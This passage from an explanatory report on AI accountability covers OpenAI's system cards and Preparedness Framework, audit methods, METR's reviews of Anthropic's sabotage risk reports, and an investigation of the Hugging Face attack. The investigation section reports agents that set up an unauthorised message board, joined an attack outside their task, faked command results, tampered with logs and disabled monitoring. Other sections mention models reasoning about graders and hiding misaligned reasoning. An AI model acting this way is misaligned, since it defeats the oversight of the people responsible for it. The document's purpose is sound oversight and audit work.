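OpenAI's reading also depends on GPT-5.3-Codex lacking long-range autonomy, which nobody had measured well. The company based its judgment on proxy tests and the opinions of internal experts, and it admits in the card that it has no robust evaluations for this ability. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

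OpenAI applies two standards of proof in the card. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached High in cybersecurity, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out. It had no definitive evidence on autonomy either, but treated the model as below the threshold. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, its own reading would have required the safeguards too. In OpenAI's defence, the framework lists long-range autonomy as a research subject, with no settled threshold.

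If the safeguards were required, OpenAI comes close to conceding in the card that it did not have them. It monitored its staff's use of Codex, but the software reviewed activity after it happened. OpenAI wrote that such monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to support a formal report on safeguards for internal use.

Using only two public documents, the Midas Project narrowed the case to what the row meant and whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI's explanation of the row is weak evidence of its meaning, because it appeared alongside the release that the stricter reading would have covered. An auditor could look for drafts and emails from April 2025, when OpenAI last updated the framework, and check whether any team had started preparing the safeguards before February. Such preparation would suggest that staff had understood the row as the Midas Project did.

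Even if everyone agreed that the safeguards were required, outsiders would struggle to judge whether they were good enough. Under the framework, safeguards should "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a misaligned model. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called this standard very vague shortly after OpenAI published it.

As far as is publicly known, California's Attorney General has not decided on either allegation. In February his office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, according to Nolan. In the autumn, the California Department of Justice said in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it was monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws in general. The state sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging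 Face Hack* (2026) mentions neither SB 53 nor the missing tiers.

### Six changes to one card

Companies also revise their frameworks and system cards after publication. OpenAI changed the Astra card six times in its first 26 days and listed the changes in a log at the top.

| Date in September | Change | Can a reader see what it replaced? |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Explained how the alignment tests relate to training; added to their limitations | No |
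| 9 | Renamed and revised the section on reasoning about graders; removed a comparison chart; added examples | No |
| 22 | Revised the HealthBench scores after finding a misconfigured run | No |
| 22 | Added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | It replaced nothing |
| 22 | Noted that some alignment tests had new versions; put Astra's results on them in an appendix | Yes, the earlier results stay in the main text |
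| 29 | Added an appendix on always-on agents | It replaced nothing |

The log omits the old and new HealthBench scores, what the misconfiguration was, and whether it had made Astra look better or worse. A clinic that chose Astra on 10 September because of its health scores could learn from the log that those scores were wrong, but it would need a copy of the card saved before 22 September to find out by how much. One more sentence with the old score, the new score and the cause would have made the entry useful.

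The alignment test results are reported better, because readers can see both the original and updated numbers, although they have to look in two places.

To reduce confusion, OpenAI also removed the comparison chart on 9 September from the section on metagaming, its term for a model reasoning about how somebody will grade or monitor it. The chart may well have been confusing, but readers can no longer use the card to check whether it showed Astra doing better or worse than an earlier model.

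In the first change, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and it identified which tests it had built after training. The timing of a test affects how much weight a good score deserves, since a model may do well on a test that resembles its training. Anyone who read the card in its first six days saw the scores without this explanation.

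A company that relies on a system card should store the copy it read, not a link, because the published page may change. The retailer cites the Astra card as evidence for the likelihood in CS-017. If it saves the file with a date and a hash, an auditor can later see the numbers that the director had.

### Scores that look comparable

OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare scores from earlier system cards directly with those in the Astra card, because the company's policies, graders and datasets change. This limits the use of old cards for checking claims of progress. The Astra card's scores for older models may also come from later versions of those models than the ones OpenAI released.

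OpenAI expanded its Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks for a model to attack, three times within ten months of introducing it. The test first appeared in the o3 system card in April 2025, and OpenAI added scenarios in the cards for GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.3-Codex. Suppose a model completes 5 of 10 scenarios, or 50%. If the developer adds 10 harder ones and the same model completes 7 of the 20, its score falls to 35%. Someone comparing the two cards might accuse the developer of having inflated the first score, even though only the test changed.

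A reader might find two different scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on a test with the same name. OpenAI may have changed the test or updated the model, results may vary between runs, or one score may be a mistake. The system cards alone rarely show which explanation is right. Comparisons within one card are more reliable because OpenAI usually ran the models on the same version of the test, but it chooses which older models to include.

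### False alarms

Some outsiders use software to watch for changes. ConductAtlas, an archive that saves copies of technology companies' policies and logs the differences, recorded a change to OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 on 4 September. ConductAtlas (2026) withdrew the record on 8 October, after newer software found identical text in the same two copies. The older software had probably treated menus, link labels or a list of related articles as part of the card.

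Another ConductAtlas record from 4 September was accurate but could mislead. One day after Astra launched, the web page for OpenAI's governance framework had dropped a link to an article on the Hugging Face incident and gained a link to Astra's safety overview. A hurried reader could have reported that OpenAI had removed the incident from its safety framework, when only the suggested reading beside it had changed.

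Relying on a summary can mislead readers. ConductAtlas' *Tiered Model Risk Classification System* described OpenAI's framework as having four tiers and forbidding the release of any model rated Critical. OpenAI's document has three tiers and does not forbid such releases. A reader who trusted the summary would have concluded that OpenAI broke its own framework on 3 September, when it released a model rated Critical. ConductAtlas has since withheld the clauses it had published, according to its *OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework*.

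ConductAtlas's withdrawal notice gives the number of the faulty record and the date and cause of the mistake. OpenAI's log entry on HealthBench gives much less detail.

### What a gap can mean

An outsider can check a card's date in minutes. Since SB 53 took effect in January, a late or missing card may be a violation. California had no such rule when Google ran Bard without a card. The date at the top of a card does not always reflect later additions. The Astra card is still dated 3 September, but its appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna appeared on 22 September. To find out whether those models had a card on time, a reader has to compare their release dates with the log.

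Missing content is harder to interpret than a missing card. OpenAI may never have assigned Astra a tier for loss of control. It may have assigned one and kept it internal, or published it somewhere other than the card, which its framework allows. Only the first would mean that it skipped part of the assessment, and a reader of the card cannot tell which happened. The absence is also difficult to confirm, because the framework's phrase "or in other reporting" means that a critic has to search everything the company has published.

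A later disclosure that seems to contradict a system card doesn't by itself show that the card was false. In the Astra card, OpenAI wrote that universal monitoring for misalignment covered all internal use of Astra models with tools. According to the Associated Press's report on the state's complaint, OpenAI disclosed early in October that agents deployed internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Both statements can be true. The agents might have run on another model, or have done this before the new monitoring began. The card might also describe what OpenAI had installed, without a guarantee that it always worked. Deciding whether the card's statement was false when OpenAI published it would require the monitoring logs and their dates.

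Readers can only partly check another promise in the Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model with Critical hacking ability until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. If that version still applied in August, OpenAI kept the promise only if it specified them before resuming the paused work on Astra, and the card gives no date for either.

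The Midas Project could make its two cases because OpenAI had written rules specific enough to test. Other companies give critics less to test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, with results from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic and a median of 18%. Many aspects of the frameworks were missing or underspecified, so a lack of allegations against a company is weak evidence of how it behaves.

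Outsiders can occasionally show that a statement is false if they can test it themselves. For instance, they might have rerun HealthBench in early September and found a different score from the one OpenAI published. They would then have had to rule out a mistake in their own set-up before accusing OpenAI of one. OpenAI announced the correction itself.

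## Audits and investigations with access to internal records

An auditor with access to OpenAI's internal files could find out whether and when the company assigned Astra a tier for loss of control. The Midas Project could only point to the gap in the system card. But a large developer keeps more records than anyone can read, so the auditor would have to decide where to start and how much to check.

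### From claims back to evidence, and from events forward

An auditor can start with a claim and work back to the evidence, which accountants call vouching. The retailer's card for version 2.4 reports no false refunds in 200 emails. The auditor asks for the stored result and checks that it belongs to version 2.4 and predates the director's approval at 15:12. If the file is missing or came from version 2.3, she has found an unsupported claim. She cannot find missing rows this way, because she starts with the rows that exist.

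To find omissions, an auditor starts from a logged event and follows it forward to the risk register or system card, a method accountants call tracing. She might list every change to an AI agent's tools from the version history and look for a matching row in the register, or a note explaining why the change needed none. If the agent gained the power to issue store credit and the register has neither, she has found an omission. Customer complaints, security tickets and the payment system's list of reversed refunds are also good starting points because other teams keep them, and a team that overlooked a risk in its register has probably overlooked it in its other records too.

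An auditor needs to check a claim about "all" of something in two directions, from the claim to the records and from the records to the claim. OpenAI wrote in the Astra card that its monitoring covered all internal use of Astra models with tools. An auditor who started from that sentence would find the monitoring software, its settings and its alerts, which would show that monitoring existed but not that it covered all use. The auditor would also have to sample sessions from the servers' own logs and check whether the software had processed each one.

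### How many rows to check

If 10% of the rows in a long register have no evidence behind them, an auditor who checks 25 rows at random has about a 7% chance (0.9^25) of seeing only supported rows. She would then report a clean result despite a serious problem in the register.

If a share *p* of rows is unsupported, the chance that *n* random rows include no unsupported ones is (1 − *p*)^*n*, the same formula that gave the chance of a clean test on the planted emails. To be 95% confident of finding at least one unsupported row for a given *p*, she needs to check enough rows to bring that chance down to 5%.

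| Unsupported share she wants to rule out | Random rows she must check, all of them sound |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The formula assumes that the register is much longer than the sample. If a register has 100 rows and ten are unsupported, a random sample of 25 will miss all ten 4.8% of the time, slightly less than the formula gives. The retailer's register has only twelve rows, so she should read them all.

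The auditor has to draw the sample herself, because the calculation is not valid if the retailer chooses the rows or learns of her choice a week ahead.

Random samples are poor at finding rare events. If one refund in 1,000 is fraudulent, a random sample of 25 refunds will include a fraudulent one only about 2.5% of the time. The auditor is more likely to find serious problems by checking refunds just under the £50 limit, releases that the director approved within seconds, and likelihood scores that somebody lowered in the week before a release. However, she can't generalize from this selection to the rest of the records.

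### An internal audit in five stages

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Google, described how a company could audit its own AI system before release. Their paper, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, draws on practice in aerospace, medical devices and finance.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Documents they collect or write |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Compare the intended use with the company's stated principles and ask whom it could harm | Product requirements, ethical review of the use, social impact assessment |
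| Mapping | Find out who built the system and who has a stake in it, interview staff, and start listing possible failures | Stakeholder map, interview transcripts, analysis of failure modes and their effects |
| Artifact collection | Gather the product team's own documents | Checklist of expected documents, model cards, datasheets |
| Testing | Try the system, including with hostile inputs, and rate the risks | Test results, chart of risks by likelihood and severity |
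| Reflection | Compare the results with the expectations set during scoping, and propose fixes | Plan for remedies, design history file, summary report |

The auditors start their list of possible failures before they collect the product team's cards, so the cards influence what they look for less than in an audit that begins with the system card. The checklist names the documents that ought to exist, which makes a missing one easy to spot. The design history file, an idea from medical device regulation, gathers the documents from every stage and comes closest to an audit trail.

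The procedure is more demanding than keeping a register. At the retailer, scoping would involve asking why the agent needs the power to pay refunds at all, a question CS-017 leaves open. Raji and colleagues illustrated the procedure with hypothetical audits, including one of a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. These showed that a company could follow the procedure, but not that following it improves products.

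Diakopoulos (2026) argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* that an internal audit's value for accountability depends on the power and independence of the unit conducting it. If the product team audits itself, he suggests calling the exercise an evaluation or assurance instead.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The retailer could also pay an outside body to certify it against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. The auditor usually starts by reading the company's documents, including its AI policy, its method for assessing risks and its statement of applicability, which lists the controls it has adopted and justifies leaving out others. She then checks whether staff follow these documents by sampling risk assessments, interviewing risk owners and looking at internal audits, management reviews and corrections of past faults. She returns each year for a smaller check and every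 third year for a full audit.

For CS-017, she would ask whether the retailer had assessed the risk using its own method, whether the right person had accepted the remaining risk, and whether the review had happened on time. She would not normally send the agent planted emails. The standard sets no maximum rate of false refunds, so a retailer that tolerates a high rate can still conform if it records and manages the risk as the standard requires.

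The certificate therefore covers how an organisation manages its AI and does not certify that any model or product is safe, accurate or legal. The organisation also proposes the scope, so a buyer should check that it includes the system they are buying. A bank, for example, could obtain a certificate that covers its customer-service tools but not its lending software.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

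METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable AI models, has come closer to a substantive audit. Since 2025 it has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models, with access to material that the public versions leave out.

The earliest reviews covered sabotage risk, the risk that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that this risk was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with a review by its own staff and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR published two more reviews in 2026, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 and *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

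| Subject | Non-public material METR saw | Main disagreement | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (October 2025) | Unredacted report, internal review, sample test data, answers to a checklist, one staff interview | The model might reason about misaligned aims without writing it down | Anthropic revised passages on training; METR's list of issues fell from 23 to 12 |
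| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Tests might miss misaligned behaviour; weak evidence on the limits of the model's abilities | METR dropped two significant and six minor issues after Anthropic's revisions |
| Automation of research by Claude Opus 4.6 (May 2026) | Survey questions, summaries of follow-up talks, some internal monitoring results | The evidence was inadequate for the conclusion | METR expected Anthropic to correct a miscounted survey answer |

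METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion each time, but its requests for the evidence behind particular claims led to corrections. In 2025 it asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for writing down misaligned reasoning. A model penalised this way might stop writing down such reasoning but still act on it. Anthropic first indicated that the training pressure on the model's written reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised the report.

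METR also asked to interview staff who had not seen the company's answers, to compare the checklist with what employees believed. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies in the one interview it had completed by publication, but a single interview offers little reassurance. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into newer models.

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to conclude that Opus 4.6 could not soon replace an entry-level researcher, and reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. Five had initially answered differently, and Anthropic had followed up with them. In March, METR wrote that all five had then changed their answers. Weeks later, once it had details of the follow-up, METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The original version of the May review, which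 METR (2026) recommends over the updated one, treats the miscount as a significant issue.

The survey's wording mattered more than the miscount. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so staff who thought the chance was 40% and staff who thought it was 1% would have given the same answer. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone. Its own tests of Opus 4.6, and months of public use without credible reports of such automation, persuaded it to agree.

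A developer's private answers can also make a reviewer less confident in its experiments. Anthropic told METR that an experiment on the model's skill at completing suspicious tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR worried slightly less about the model but became more likely to expect undetected problems in the other experiments.

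Anthropic withheld little from the public versions of the sabotage reports, and METR could read the redacted text. The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR found them reasonable on the whole, though it thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm. Readers can't see the redacted text, but they can learn from METR's review that it had no large influence on METR's conclusions. In 2025, some of the redacted details did matter to METR's assessment. METR recommended a summary, and Anthropic then added a description of what it had shared.

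METR published reviews of both the original and the revised reports, so there is a record of the claims that Anthropic later changed. OpenAI's log of changes to the Astra card includes the original claims for only some entries.

One weakness in the terms of the 2026 reviews was that Anthropic could veto publication, a right that METR wanted to remove in future. METR did publish both reviews, and Anthropic's check for sensitive information led METR to reword only one minor issue, in the March review. The reviews also came too late to delay the release of Opus 4.6, which had been in public use for weeks when METR finished the first one.

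METR has also tried the approach across companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. The companies then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose.

### Records of the Hugging Face attack

An investigation after an incident, like tracing, starts from an event. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face left an unusually large number of records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI examining these records.

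The agents had communicated on a message board that they had set up without permission. OpenAI supplied a copy, from which the investigators reconstructed more than 70,000 messages and files. It also supplied about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. By matching the transcripts with the board's contents, the investigators established that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The written reasoning also showed that agents knew the attack was outside their task and that most seemed to be looking for information about how the test would score them, which the investigators could only have guessed from the messages alone.

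OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Because of that selection, the set was a poor basis for estimating how many agents on the board stayed out of the intrusion. After the investigators noted that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had interacted with the board, a set that overlapped with the first.

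To check for missing transcripts, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript each one came from. They estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had pieces missing, so they contained a bit over 90% of that activity. Even tracing all 100 messages would not have ruled out that about 3% of the messages they sampled from were written by agents they had never seen.

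Other gaps limited what the records could prove:

- **Times.** The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but none for individual actions. The investigators reconstructed these and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.
- **Altered transcripts.** In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the recorded result of some of their own commands. The cases found were small, obvious tests, but a subtler forgery would have been harder to notice.
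- **The message board.** OpenAI copied it on 20 July. Agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it by the day before, so they could have changed or deleted entries. The investigators thought this unlikely but could not exclude it.
- **Other channels.** Some agents passed information through places that the copy did not include.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists attempts to tamper with logs among its main findings. These attempts are a good reason to store an agent's logs where the agent cannot access them and to give hashes of the logs to a third party.

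Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators could not read everything and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model overlooked a large amount of data for one draft chart and invented differences between two datasets. METR noticed no case in which it deliberately misled the investigators, but could not rule this out. A human reader would have made fewer such errors but could not have covered the material in six days. Spot checks by people and analysis by a model from another developer would be sensible precautions next time.

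The scope that OpenAI and the investigators had agreed excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and remedies worked. According to The Decoder, METR had called for independent investigations to examine root causes too, and acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI's own report drew partly on the investigators' work, but they did not see it before publication and did not check its claims.

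OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it limited the published excerpts of raw reasoning to 30, though the private report had more than 100. METR admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced its judgement calls in drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions. It accepted no payment, but OpenAI supplied the computing credits, worth roughly $400,000.

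### Audit as ritual

Michael Power, an accounting scholar, criticised the spread of auditing in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that auditors often examine an organisation's systems for controlling its work without examining the work itself. In his view, organisations learn to produce records that are easy to audit, and the audits reassure people without improving much.

An auditor certifying a company's AI management mostly checks that the company follows its own procedures, and this kind of check can miss faults in the evidence. An auditor with a checklist would have recorded that Anthropic's staff survey existed, had 16 respondents and supported the claim. METR found the survey's faults by reading the questions and asking what had happened to the five dissenting answers.

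According to Diakopoulos, an audit only produces information, which regulators, courts, customers or the public then have to understand and use. How useful it is depends on the auditor's independence, access and methods, and on policies that secure them. Good methods make it harder for the company to dismiss the findings. An audit may still miss some harms, such as those that become visible only over a long period.

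Someone must also have the power to act on what the audit finds. Raji and colleagues placed their audit before the launch decision, so that a company could still change or cancel the product. METR's reviews of Opus 4.6 led Anthropic to improve its reports, but the model was already on sale. I would therefore judge an audit less by the amount of documentation than by whether a bad result could have stopped or changed anything.

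### Embedded evaluators by late November 2026

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring outside evaluators into their companies and give them the same kind of access as employees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for this. Outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, but the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in the outcome because it wants to be one of the evaluators.

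Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-level access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question.

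The arrangement produced a report within three weeks, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. It was much more heavily redacted than the earlier reviews. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR disclosed this and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing but cannot weigh the evidence themselves, and METR notes that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

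The other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Anthropic's criteria for independence exclude evaluators that depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic, but it has more to lose from a harsh report than METR does.

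An outside review can also depend on someone requesting it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body, may request an external review of the company's risk reports, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August 2026 edition.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. OpenAI presents the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that it and other companies signed in September. The agreements are a start, but they are not yet evidence that the evaluators can see what they need.

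Evaluators also need staff who will talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for, in its words, violating policies on sensitive company information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report reprinted as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which evaluators can't learn from logs.
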